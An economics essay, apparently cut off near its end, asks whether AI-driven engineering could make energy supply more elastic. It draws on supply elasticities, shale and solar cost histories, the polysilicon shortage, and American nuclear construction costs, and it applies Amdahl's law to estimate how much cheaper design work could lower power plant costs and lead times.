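# Could AI-accelerated engineering make energy supply highly elastic?

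## What would it mean for energy supply to be elastic?

The elasticity of energy supply measures how much producers increase output when energy prices rise. A surge in demand mostly increases output if supply is elastic, but mostly raises prices if it is inelastic, with the extra revenue going to the owners of existing wells, power stations and grid connections. AI has made this question pressing because it runs in data centres, which used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024. Their consumption had more than doubled in five years, and *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites projections that their share will reach 9 to 17% by 2030. AI may also speed up the design, construction and approval of new energy supply.

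Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued both sides of the resulting dispute before a US Senate committee on 8 May 2025. He told Senator Ted Budd that robots will eventually make chips and network equipment ever more cheaply, but "an electron is an electron", so the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy" (Cristiano Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). On that view, energy stays scarce after AI has made everything else cheap, and its owners profit greatly. Senator John Curtis then asked how to protect ordinary ratepayers. Altman proposed making new generation easy and profitable to build. He said "the market will do that" and that rates might even fall (Office of Senator John Curtis, *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*). He expected natural gas to meet the demand at first and hoped advanced fission and fusion would follow.

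The two answers do not contradict each other. Convergence concerns energy's share of the cost of AI, and energy could make up nearly all of that cost while being very cheap. That share is still small. *Market Developments and the Impact of AI on Energy Demand* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts electricity at 13 to 15% of total costs for data-centre companies. A commentator in City Journal, a policy magazine, estimated that every $100 billion spent on data centres leads to about $100 billion spent on power over a decade, which would be a far larger share. The IMF figure deserves more weight because the magazine does not show how its estimate was calculated. Altman's prediction is therefore about a later stage, and whether it would help or hurt everyone who buys power depends on how supply responds.

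### Elasticity and rent

Supply elasticity is the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. A 10% price rise brings 2% more energy if the elasticity is 0.2 and 30% more if it is 3. Economists call supply elastic when the figure is above 1. Demand elasticity is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. *Chapter 3 Quantification*, part of an introductory economics textbook, shows that a 1% price rise changes buyers' total spending by roughly one minus the demand elasticity, in percent. If demand elasticity is 0.3, a 1% price rise cuts the quantity bought by about 0.3% and raises total spending by about 0.7%.

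Some of that extra money covers the higher cost of extra production. The rest is scarcity rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a supplier producing, earned because others cannot add supply. Suppose a power station would keep running at a price of $40 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $70. The owner earns a scarcity rent of $30 per megawatt-hour. If competitors are free to build but need four years to do it, the $30 is a quasi-rent, a scarcity rent that lasts only until new capacity is built. Its duration depends on the lead time, the time from the decision to add capacity to the first delivered power. A permanent scarcity rent can shift wealth towards energy owners for good. A quasi-rent encourages companies to build new plants, so some of it is useful, but it becomes a concern if it grows too large or lasts too long.

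### Fuel, capacity and delivered power

"Energy" in this dispute covers several goods, and having plenty of one does not relieve a shortage of another. A data centre needs fuel (or sun, wind or hot rock), a plant to turn it into electricity, and a grid connection, which here means the studies, approvals and upgrades required before a plant or large user can join the grid.

In early 2025, for example, the United States had plenty of cheap natural gas but too little capacity to turn it into electricity and deliver it where customers needed it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, described gas production as booming and access to fuel as a "nonissue". But makers of gas turbines had orders stretching past 2028, so a developer who ordered one then was unlikely to get power before 2030, even though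 the plant itself can be built in as little as a year. Waits were even longer in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, where new sites faced up to seven years without electricity from the grid. In Memphis, the AI company xAI avoided waiting for the grid by renting gas generators that came by road, at a far higher cost per unit of power than a large plant.

The supply of electricity over a year can be fairly elastic even if the supply of firm power, electricity available whenever it is needed whatever the weather, is not. Nameplate capacity, the maximum output that plants can produce in ideal conditions, grew by 172 gigawatts in the United States between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 gigawatts. But PJM, the country's largest grid operator, counts only a fraction of each plant's capacity towards meeting peak demand: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore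 wind and 13% for solar. When CSIS applied those fractions to the whole national fleet, it found that effective capacity had not grown and may have fallen. The calculation is rough, since weather and peak demand differ between regions. American developers installed a record 30 gigawatts of solar in 2024, which at PJM's fraction amounts to about 4 gigawatts of effective capacity.

### From elasticity to price

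A short formula connects all this to prices. *Equilibrium Displacement Models*, a set of university course notes, derives it in a few lines. Suppose demand shifts up by some percentage, so that buyers would take that much more at the old price. The price starts to rise. Each 1% on the price trims what buyers want by the demand elasticity and raises what producers offer by the supply elasticity, and the market settles once the two have closed the gap between them. So:

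percentage price rise ≈ percentage demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Take a demand shift of 30% and a demand elasticity of 0.3. If supply elasticity is 0.2, the price rises by 30 ÷ 0.5, or about 60%. If it is 3, the price rises by 30 ÷ 3.3, or about 9%. The numbers are illustrative, and the approximation holds properly only for small changes, which 30% is not. The textbook chapter also gives an exact version for the case where both elasticities stay constant as prices move:

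| Supply elasticity | Price rise (approximate) | Price rise (exact) | Rise in quantity (exact) | Rise in total spending (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% | 11% | 88% |
| 3 | 9% | 8% | 27% | 37% |

With inelastic supply, buyers spend 88% more and get 11% more energy. Roughly four-fifths of the extra spending goes to higher prices for energy that producers were already selling. If the old price covered their costs, this money is rent. With elastic supply, a little over a fifth of the extra spending goes to higher prices for existing output, and the rest pays for new output.

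A 30% shift in demand is large compared with current forecasts for data centres. If data centres' share of American electricity consumption rose from 4.5% to 17%, the top of the projected range for 2030, and all other use stayed constant, total demand would rise by about 15%. A 30% shift fits a longer boom, or one in which AI also leads to growth in factories and robots that need power.

### Why the period matters

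The supply elasticity of an energy source depends on the period over which it is measured, so a figure given without a period means almost nothing. Within an hour, a grid operator can use only existing plants, starting with the cheapest. Over a year or so, owners can postpone a retirement or run old plants harder. New plants take several years, and new factories for turbines or reactor parts take even longer. Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, told the same Senate hearing that the existing grid had "some level of elasticity" and that the industry would consume it. After that, any further capacity has to be built.

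Natural gas has some of the clearest estimates. In *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas*, Hausman and Kellogg (2015) used weather to isolate price changes unrelated to the cost of drilling, since a cold month drains gas storage and raises prices in the months that follow. Using data from 2002 to 2010, they measured how many new wells American companies drilled in response and estimated a supply elasticity of 0.09 in the short run and 0.81 in the long run. The long-run figure is higher because drilling adjusts gradually, with each month's activity depending strongly on the previous month's. Their coefficients imply that about half of the full response occurs within six months. They also estimated demand elasticities of 0.09 to 0.16 in the short run, depending on the type of customer, and about 0.4 overall in the long run.

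With those figures, the formula implies that a 10% rise in gas demand raises the price by around 45% in the short run, ignoring gas in storage, and by only about 8% in the long run. These numbers are shaky. Hausman and Kellogg acknowledge that their estimates are imprecise, and they cite another study that put the long-run supply elasticity between 0.10 and 0.42. Their estimates also use wells drilled as a stand-in for gas produced, which responds later. Most of the sample predates the shale boom, which took off around 2007, so today's industry may respond differently.

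Oil supply responds more slowly. *What is the effect of EU's fuel-tax cuts on Russia's oil income?* (2022) surveys earlier work and gives a range of 0 to 0.27 for the elasticity of global supply within one year. Its long-run scenario uses only 0.13, in line with a model of the response over three years. Even three years is a short time for oil, because new conventional fields take several years to bring into production.

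Researchers know much more about how electricity buyers respond to prices than about how producers do. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (Kudela, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) pools 4,720 estimates from 462 studies and corrects for the tendency of journals to publish large effects. The resulting demand elasticity is 0.16 in the short run, 0.33 at intermediate horizons (close to the 0.3 in the example above) and 0.38 in the long run, as people replace buildings and appliances. The studies with the most reliable methods gave only 0.09 in the short run. Responsiveness has not trended upward over nine decades of data, despite smart meters and automation. If that continues, buyers will do little to hold prices down, and the price change in the formula will depend mostly on the supply elasticity.

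Data centres barely figure in that record, though, because the typical estimate uses data from the 1980s. They are probably even less sensitive to price now. Electricity makes up 13 to 15% of a data-centre company's costs, so doubling its price would raise total costs by about the same percentage. CSIS found that developers cared far more about how soon they could get power than about its price. If Altman's convergence came about, energy would make up most of the cost of AI and users would notice every rise in its price, so data-centre demand might well become more elastic.

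There is no comparable pooled estimate for electricity supply, but the IMF study gives a sense of the range. In its model, AI raises American electricity supply by 8% by 2030, compared with a world without the AI boom. If the big AI companies help clear obstacles to new supply, the price rises by 0.9%, which implies a supply elasticity of about 9 over five years. If renewables expand more slowly and nobody adds to planned grid investment, the price rises by as much as 8.6%, and the implied elasticity is below 1. The difference comes from how freely people can build, since the available technology is much the same in both cases.

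The historical evidence on electricity appears at first to contradict the formula. Watten and colleagues estimate that each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered average American residential electricity prices by about 0.4%, which adds up to about 6% for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. To isolate the effect of data centres, they used the length of highway planned for each state in 1947, which plausibly influenced where data centres were built but did not directly affect power prices. Planned highway length predicts data-centre growth fairly weakly, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but their test rules out a price increase with some confidence.

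The explanation is that retail customers pay roughly the average cost of the system, much of which is fixed. A new large customer helps pay for existing wires and plants, and the new plants that utilities build for it tend to be cheaper than the old ones. Watten and colleagues call this building response the "build margin". On the "operating margin", by contrast, the grid runs more expensive plants and wholesale prices rise. Their result holds only while nothing prevents construction, and they warn that supply constraints could reverse it. Their data end in 2024, before the sharpest rises in what grid operators pay to keep plants available. The formula above describes wholesale prices much better than household bills, which change later and by less.

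### What AI could change

AI could lower the cost of a plant, shorten its lead time, or reduce how steeply costs rise as more plants are built. People tend to call all three "cheap energy", but strictly speaking, only the last two affect elasticity. A lower plant cost shifts the supply curve down, so producers offer more at any price, but they may not respond any faster or more strongly when the price rises.

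Suppose that, in the earlier example, AI cuts the cost of supplying power by 20%. The course notes treat a cost change as if producers received a different price, so supply expands by 20% times its elasticity. With a supply elasticity of 0.2, supply expands by 4% and the price falls by only about 8%. With an elasticity of 3, supply expands by 60% and the price falls by about 18%. Combined with the 30% increase in demand, the saving leaves the price 52% above its original level in the inelastic case and 9% below it in the elastic one. If companies cannot build many plants, cheaper plants mostly raise profit margins for the few that can build. The approximation is poor for changes this large, and it overstates the benefit in the inelastic case because a better design for new plants does not lower the running costs of old ones.

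A shorter lead time need not change the price that the market eventually reaches, but the market gets there sooner. If new capacity takes six years to build, the owners of existing plants collect their quasi-rent for six years. If AI cuts that to three, they collect it for about half as long, and investors who expect the new plants may be less willing to pay scarcity prices for old ones. Supply elasticity over ten years might not change, but elasticity over three years, which is the one that matters in a fast AI boom, would be much higher.

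How steeply costs rise as construction expands depends on what becomes scarce. Developers use the best sites first, then bid against each other for turbines, transformers, electricians and connections to parts of the grid with spare capacity. AI would make costs rise less steeply if, for example, it found many more good sites for geothermal wells, or if robots could staff the hundredth building site as cheaply as the tenth. A better power-plant design would not have this effect if it depended on the same few turbine factories.

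## Has better engineering made energy supply elastic before?

Shale oil and gas in America and solar panels both went from marginal to mainstream because engineers got much better at producing them. They are the obvious precedents for the claim that AI could do the same for other energy sources, but people cite them because they succeeded. Duraisamy argues in *Ode to relentless engineering* that we underestimate engineering, citing solar, batteries and supercomputers, but acknowledges that these examples are a biased sample because other promising technologies never scaled. Shale and solar can therefore show how engineering changes supply when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds.

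### Shale

Oil and gas companies used to spend much of their effort searching. Conventional deposits lie in scattered pockets of porous rock, and a company might drill many dry holes before it hit a good deposit. *Trophy Hunting vs. Manufacturing Energy* (Newell, Prest and Vissing, 2016) quotes an industry expert who compared this to hunting big game for trophies. The oil and gas in shale are spread much more evenly over large areas. Companies had long known where the shale was, but the rock is so tight that almost no oil or gas flows out by itself.

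To reach the oil or gas in shale, a crew drills down 4,000 to 13,000 feet, then turns and drills sideways through the rock for another 2,000 to 7,000 feet. Explosive charges punch holes in the well's steel lining. Pumps then force millions of gallons of water, sand and chemicals through the holes until the rock cracks, and the sand holds the cracks open so the oil or gas can escape. If one well works, the next one will probably work too, which is why people in the industry liken shale drilling to manufacturing. Hausman and Kellogg note that companies had used both sideways drilling and fracturing for half a century before they became cheap enough for large-scale production. American gas output was flat from 1990 to 2007 and then grew by 25% in six years.

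In *The Unconventional Oil Supply Boom*, Newell and Prest studied how much more responsive this made supply, using records of more than 150,000 oil wells in five states. They separately estimated how much a higher price led companies to drill more wells, finish them sooner or pump more from old ones. Nearly all of the response came from drilling. A 1% price rise led companies to drill 1.6% more shale wells and 1.3% more conventional ones. The extra wells were somewhat less productive, so the long-run supply elasticity was lower, at 1.2 for shale and 1.1 for conventional oil.

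These two figures are almost the same, yet Newell and Prest also find that the shale revolution made the American supply response, measured in barrels, 13 times larger. The response grew because a shale well produces about ten times as much oil as a conventional well at first and five times as much over its life, and companies now drill many more of them. The multiple is rough, since an earlier version, Newell and Prest (2017), put it at nine. Natural gas shows the same pattern. Using records of about 62,000 Texas gas wells, Newell and colleagues found that drilling responded equally strongly to price for shale and conventional wells. The supply response was about three times larger for shale because each well produced about three times as much gas.

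Strictly speaking, then, better engineering hardly changed the elasticity of oil and gas supply, but it did make the industry bigger. That still protects buyers, because an extra million barrels a day of demand is a smaller percentage of a bigger market and raises the price less. The extra size helps much less if demand grows as fast as supply, as it might in an AI boom.

Newell and Prest also simulated how fast the extra oil would arrive if the price rose permanently from $50 to $80 a barrel, an increase of 60%. Dividing their results by American output in 2014, which was 8.8 million barrels a day, gives a rough elasticity for each period:

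| Time since the price rise | Extra output (million barrels a day) | Share of 2014 output | Implied supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 7% | 0.1 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 16% | 0.3 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 27% | 0.5 |
| 5 years | 4.2 | 48% | 0.8 |

Even shale, which many analysts regard as the most nimble part of the oil industry, therefore stays inelastic for years.

The 2026 war with Iran tested how much shale output responds to higher prices. After the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz removed about 15% of the world's oil supply from the market, and American crude rose from an average of $61 a barrel to a peak of $115. Kilian and Patel (2026), in *What the Iran War Teaches Us about the Price Elasticity of Oil*, compared the three months after the attack with the three months before. The average price rose by 61% and shale output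 by 1.2%, so the supply elasticity over one quarter was 0.02. If a rival one-month estimate of 0.62 were correct, output would have risen by 26% in March alone.

Drilling itself accounts for little of the delay. Some crews can now drill and complete a well in under four weeks. But in satellite records of 21,299 wells, the median time from the rig's arrival to the first oil was 5.7 months, and Kilian and Patel add one or two months for finding a rig and preparing the site. Companies also have to secure leases and permits, build roads and arrange pipelines for the gas that comes up with the oil. Many drill several wells on one site before completing any.

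Price expectations also held back output. At the end of March 2026, oil for delivery in 2027 cost little more than the $67 a barrel it had sold for just before the war. Producers who started a well then would have sold most of its oil at around that price. Ma (2026) reported in April that oil executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas expected supply to change little. Activity did increase, with 184 crews fracturing wells by May, up from 166 at the start of April, according to Semafor.

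Forecasts by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) give a sense of the slower response. In January, before the war, EIA (2026) expected the country to produce 13.3 million barrels of oil a day in 2027, with American crude at about $50 a barrel, according to the trade magazine JPT. By October, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) had raised the forecast to 14.3 million, with the international benchmark price at $84. The price rise is close to the one Newell and Prest simulated, but the extra million barrels a day is less than the 1.4 to 2.4 million they found after one to two years. The gap mostly disappears if producers were planning on a price nearer $67. The comparison is loose, because forecasts also change for reasons other than price. Still, AI's demand for power raises the same difficulty, because a company that suspects the boom will fade has little reason to build for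 it, however high prices are today.

### Who gained from cheap gas

Shale gas did eventually get rid of a large rent. Hausman and Kellogg estimated that gas would have cost $7.33 per thousand cubic feet in 2013 if supply had stayed as it was in 2007. The actual price was about $3.88, so the boom made gas 47% cheaper. They assumed that the elasticity of supply was the same in both years and attributed the whole price drop to a shift in the supply curve.

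Gas buyers gained about $74 billion a year. Power companies and their customers got roughly $25 billion of this, industry $22 billion, households $17 billion and commercial users $11 billion. Producers as a group lost $26 billion a year. Old wells cost almost nothing to run, so their owners would have earned about $63 billion a year at the higher price, but they earned $33 billion. Part of that income repaid past drilling and part was scarcity rent. New wells added only $4 billion in profit.

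Under the other plausible elasticities that Hausman and Kellogg tried, buyers gained between $45 billion and $93 billion, and producers lost in every case. Texas, which had many old wells, lost $8.3 billion a year, while Pennsylvania, which had produced little gas before shale, gained $5.4 billion. Distributors passed on their savings in full, but fertiliser makers kept most of theirs, at gas producers' expense, because world markets set the price of fertiliser.

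If AI makes new power plants much cheaper, the owners of existing plants could lose in the same way. The gains will reach households only if competition or a regulator forces each later stage, from the grid to the retailer, to pass them on.

### Solar panels and the learning rate

Oil and gas companies use up their best sites, and the next ones are usually harder. Solar manufacturers have no such problem in the factory. Their costs have followed a pattern that engineers call Wright's law, in which each doubling of cumulative production cuts the unit cost by a roughly constant percentage, the learning rate:

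unit cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%. Suppose a panel costs $100 when manufacturers have made a million of them. At two million it costs $80, at four million $64, and after ten doublings, or about a billion panels, $11. The formula does not include time, so how fast the cost falls each year depends on how fast cumulative production grows. If it grows by 30% a year, a doubling takes 2.6 years and the cost falls by about 8% a year. Solar panels have had a learning rate of 20% or more for decades, while 10 to 20% is common in other industries.

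Forecasters badly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. The paper also notes that coal, oil and gas cost about as much as they did 140 years ago, after adjusting for inflation, despite huge advances in how companies extract them. Shale fits that history because it was a large improvement that offset depletion for a while.

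Strong demand for solar panels raises their price in the short run, but over a decade the learning rate lowers it as manufacturers gain production experience. Duraisamy cites estimates from a US government laboratory that electricity from large American solar farms cost about 35 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and under 5 cents in 2024. By then, panels sold for around 10 cents per watt in China. The world's solar capacity passed one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) in 2022 and two terawatts in late 2024.

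Solar has kept growing since. China added about 315 gigawatts in 2025. In the United States, solar output rose by 28% that year, the largest increase on record, even though the federal government had cut subsidies, cancelled approvals for major projects and put tariffs on equipment. Apricitas' 2026 analysis *America's Electricity Gap* reports that American developers planned to complete more than 40 gigawatts of solar and 22 gigawatts of batteries over the following year. EIA expects solar's share of American generation to reach 8% in 2026 and 9% in 2027.

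But cheap solar panels have not made electricity cheap for American homes. Residential prices have risen by more than 40% since 2020, which Apricitas attributes to demand growing faster than power infrastructure. Solar has not yet added much firm power either. Batteries are the main way to store solar power for the evening. American battery capacity is on course to double in two years, but batteries still deliver only about 0.2% of the electricity the country uses.

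### The polysilicon shortage

The long decline in solar panel prices stopped for about four years in the 2000s because polysilicon, the highly purified silicon used to make solar cells, ran short. Solar companies had relied heavily on leftovers from the computer-chip industry. These were no longer enough after Germany made its payments for solar power more generous in 2004 and demand rose sharply. A new polysilicon plant took two or three years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Polysilicon sold for about $25 a kilogram in 2003, and by early 2008 the price for immediate delivery had passed $400.

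Panels at the time used roughly 10 grams of silicon per watt. That much silicon cost 25 cents at $25 a kilogram and $4 at $400 a kilogram, and $4 per watt was about the selling price of a finished panel. Few manufacturers could have survived paying $400 a kilogram, and most bought silicon at much lower prices under long contracts. Even so, panel prices stopped falling between 2004 and 2008 although cumulative production kept doubling, and the few established silicon producers made exceptional profits.

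Those profits were a quasi-rent, and they attracted the investment that ended them. New plants, many of them in China, started up as the financial crisis and a cut in Spanish subsidies reduced demand. Polysilicon fell to around $60 a kilogram by the end of 2009 and, after a brief recovery, to below $20 by the end of 2012. By then, panel prices had fallen from close to $4 per watt in 2008 to less than $1. Some investors arrived too late. Hemlock Semiconductor, an American producer, announced a $1.2 billion plant in Tennessee in December 2008 and abandoned it six years later without starting commercial production. A shorter cycle followed in the 2020s, when polysilicon rose from about $7 a kilogram in 2020 to nearly $40 in 2022 and fell back below $10 by 2024.

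Better design would have done little to prevent the first shortage. Producers already knew how to purify silicon, using a process from the 1950s. They needed to believe that demand would last, and then to build factories faster.

### Why small units learn faster

A one-gigawatt power station has the same capacity as two million 500-watt solar panels. A panel maker can try a change on one production line, measure the result within weeks and scrap a bad batch at little cost. The builder of a large power station may wait ten years to learn whether a change worked, and by then many of the people who made the change will have left.

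Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared a wide range of energy technologies by the size and cost of a single unit. Those with smaller units tended to spread faster and have higher learning rates. This is a correlation, and small units tend to have other advantages, such as being standardized and made in factories. Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, put more weight on those features. They sort technologies by design complexity and by how much each unit needs to be adapted to its site or user. Solar panels are simple and identical everywhere, whereas nuclear plants are complex and usually adapted to the site. In several countries, nuclear plants have become more expensive as companies built more of them. If Malhotra and Schmidt are right, making a plant smaller will not help much as long as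 it remains complicated and every site needs its own version.

Factories make solar panels, but crews install them one site at a time. Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of Hardware and Soft Technology Evolution*, separated hardware improvements from improvements in "soft technology", such as installation methods and permitting procedures. Soft technology accounted for only 10 to 15% of the fall in the cost of solar systems since 1980.

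Companies drill thousands of shale wells a year in similar rock, and each well costs only about $4 million to $12 million. Although the wells aren't made in factories, this gave the companies far more chances to learn than builders of large power stations get.

### Design or experience?

AI can offer design and analysis long before it can offer decades of production experience, so it matters which of the two made solar panels and shale cheap. The learning curve cannot show which it was. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law, which predicts costs from cumulative production, gave the best forecasts, but a rule in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year did nearly as well. Production usually grows at a steady rate too, so cost declines caused by research look almost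 the same in the data as those caused by experience.

Two studies have separated the causes of the fall in solar panel costs. *Beyond the Learning Curve* (Nemet, 2006) attributes most of the decline from the 1970s to 2001 to larger factories, more efficient panels and cheaper silicon, and finds that production experience was only weakly connected to those three factors. *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) covers 1980 to 2012 and finds that research and development contributed most over the whole period. Higher efficiency alone accounted for almost a quarter of the decline. After 2001, bigger factories contributed almost as much as research and development. Learning by doing, in the narrow sense of workers and managers improving with practice, contributed less than either.

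Research contributed the most to making solar cheap, but much of it took place inside companies that paid for it out of growing sales and had to test ideas in furnaces and test rigs to find out whether they worked. Bigger factories, the other main contributor, need capital and customers. This suggests that AI could speed up a large part of what made solar cheap, but not most of it without a growing market.

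In shale, the effects of experience and analysis are harder to separate. The average new shale well produced about 150 barrels a day in 2005 and nearly 400 in 2015, and Newell and Prest attribute the steady rise to improving technology rather than swings in the oil price. *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms* (Covert 2015) examines how companies in North Dakota chose how much water and sand to pump into each well. Their choices improved slowly, and at the end of 2011 captured only about two-thirds of the profit available from fracturing. The companies rarely experimented, and most gave too much weight to results from their own wells and too little to their competitors'. Software that analysed every well on record could probably have closed much of that gap sooner, but it would still have needed data from several years of drilling.

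## How much of the cost and time of new power could cheap thinking remove?

AI can already do a lot of the design, analysis and paperwork for a power plant, and it may soon do most of it for very little money. But someone still has to buy the steel, pour the concrete and wait for the turbine to arrive. How much AI can cut a plant's cost and lead time therefore depends mainly on how much of each comes from design, analysis and paperwork.

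### The part that AI does not speed up

Suppose AI speeds up a share p of a task by a factor of s and leaves the rest alone. The accelerated part now takes p/s of the original time and the rest still takes 1 − p, so:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), however good the AI is. The formula also works for cost if s is the factor by which the work becomes cheaper.

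If engineering and management make up 30% of the cost of a $6 billion plant, and AI makes that work ten times cheaper, the plant's cost falls by a factor of 1 / (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, to about $4.4 billion. Making the work a hundred times cheaper lowers the plant's cost only to $4.2 billion, so almost all of the possible saving comes from the first tenfold improvement.

Suppose a power project has a lead time of eight years, three of which are spent on design, analysis and preparing documents. If AI does that work ten times faster, the three years become about four months and the project takes 5.3 years, which is about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take five years because the remaining work would be no faster.

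Speeding up a task doesn't always shorten the lead time, because many tasks overlap. If engineers finish their drawings while the developer is waiting for a turbine, faster drawing saves no time. American gas plants in early 2025 were an extreme case, because the wait for a turbine was much longer than the year or so of construction. Halving construction time would have cut the lead time from about five years to four and a half.

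Building faster also saves money, because builders pay interest on what they have spent until the plant starts earning. If a builder spends evenly over eight years at 8% interest, the interest adds about 38% to the basic cost. Over five years it adds about 22%, so the total bill is 12% lower even if nothing else gets cheaper. Comparisons of plant costs often miss this saving because they use the "overnight" cost, which leaves out interest.

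### What the money buys

Cost breakdowns don't list thinking separately, so the closest measure is a plant's indirect costs, which cover engineering, supervision, licensing and management but not materials or direct labour. Accountants classify these costs differently for different kinds of plant, so the shares below are round estimates, accurate enough to compare the four but not to plan a project.

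| Type of project | Where most of the other money goes | Rough share for engineering, management and licensing | Fall in total cost if that work becomes ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant in the United States | Concrete and steel structures, site labour, reactor equipment | 35% | 32% |
| Gas plant | Turbines, generators, site labour | 15% | 14% |
| Utility solar farm | Panels, steel frames, cabling, installation crews | 10% | 9% |
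| Geothermal well field | Drilling rigs, steel casing, cement, pumping | 10% | 9% |

Even if the solar figure were twice as high, making the work ten times cheaper would take only 18% off the cost of a solar farm. Decades of research made solar panels cheap, but that research went into improving the panels and the factories that make them, long before anyone planned a particular farm.

By this simple calculation, nuclear power would gain the most. The 35% is a high estimate, however, because indirect costs also include temporary buildings and payroll taxes, which AI does not directly make cheaper.

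### Why American reactors became more expensive

The best evidence on indirect costs comes from Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. They found a learning rate of −115% in the overnight costs of 107 American nuclear plants, which means that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Companies' switching between designs doesn't fully explain the increase, because costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that had been built in large numbers, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

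They split the cost of one standard type of plant, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs caused 72% of the increase, which is larger than their share of the plant's total cost. The biggest contributors were engineering services at head office, supervisors on site, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

The reactor had not changed, but it needed much more engineering and supervision. A government cost database listed several reasons in 1988. Safety rules multiplied, and designers had to revise drawings that crews were already building from. Crews then tore out and rebuilt finished work. Managers spent their time on inspections, and morale fell. Eash-Gates and colleagues could not measure how much each of these contributed to the rise in indirect costs.

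More precise figures exist for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its design stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, but by the end of that period workers were installing 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. In interviews from the period, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because materials or tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or another crew was in the way. Productivity has not improved since. At the two most recent American projects, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, crews installed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.

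AI could help reduce some of the indirect cost. Software can check a revised drawing against every other drawing overnight and schedule crews so that they don't get in each other's way. But much of the indirect cost came from people responding to rules and to one another, and that part would shrink only if the rules or the organisations changed too.

### Savings beyond the design office

All of the calculations so far include only the savings from replacing engineers' hours with AI. This is a serious weakness, because a better design can also use less concrete, need fewer workers and cause fewer mistakes. When it does, the engineers' share of the bill understates what better engineering is worth.

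The formula can take this into account if each part of the cost has its own share and its own factor:

new cost ÷ old cost = p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + p₃/s₃ + …

Engineering and management make up 30% of the cost of the $6 billion plant discussed earlier. We can assume that site labour makes up another 30%, and materials and equipment 40%. AI again makes engineering and management ten times cheaper. Better scheduling raises the productive part of a worker's day from 25% to 50%, which halves the labour bill, and a leaner design cuts materials and equipment by a fifth. The new cost is 3% + 15% + 32% = 50% of the old one, or $3 billion, compared with $4.4 billion if only engineering and management get cheaper. These factors are made up, but none of them is absurd. Most of the extra saving comes from better use of the time of site workers, whom AI has not replaced.

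Better analysis could make drilling cheaper, even though analysts' salaries might be a tiny part of the budget. In *Scaling Physics Intelligence for the Earth's Subsurface*, Wen (2026) recalls that about half of all exploratory wells succeeded when she worked in an oil and gas team early in her career. At that rate, a company drills an average of two wells for each success. If better analysis raised the success rate to 80%, the company would need only 1.25 on average, so each successful well would cost 37.5% less.

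The containment building shows how strong this effect can be, and also that it can go the wrong way. Eash-Gates and colleagues model the direct cost of each part of the structure roughly as:

cost = volume × (cost of materials per cubic metre + hourly wage ÷ cubic metres installed per worker-hour)

A design change that reduces the volume saves both materials and labour. Westinghouse's newer reactor, the AP1000, went the other way. Its designers separated the steel shell from the surrounding concrete so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor in an emergency without human action. Each layer then had to support itself. The steel became five times as thick as in 1987, which was the largest cause of the rise in the building's cost over the next three decades. To offset the extra material, crews would have had to install steel ten times faster. The designers were pursuing safety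 and simplicity, and an AI with the same instructions might well have made the same choice.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that automating on-site work would cut the cost of the containment building by 34% from its 2017 level, and that stronger steel and concrete would cut it by 37%. Neither would bring it back down to its 1976 cost. The building accounted for only 3 to 4% of a plant's total cost in the 1970s and 1980s, so these figures are only a guide to what is possible in other large structures.

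The argument about better design is probably right in direction, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is. To find out, researchers could compare finished plants designed with and without AI under the same safety rules, measuring the tonnes of steel and concrete per megawatt, the labour-hours per tonne and the hours spent redoing work. If engineering bills fall but those three numbers don't, the simple formula was right. Lower cost estimates would prove very little, because the nuclear industry's estimates have differed so much from what crews achieved. Solar farms and wells will provide the first good data because companies finish so many of them each year.

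### Cheap thinking in research

Besides helping to plan particular plants, AI might invent a cheaper kind of plant. Intellectual work seems to make up a much larger share of inventing a new kind of plant than of building a particular one.

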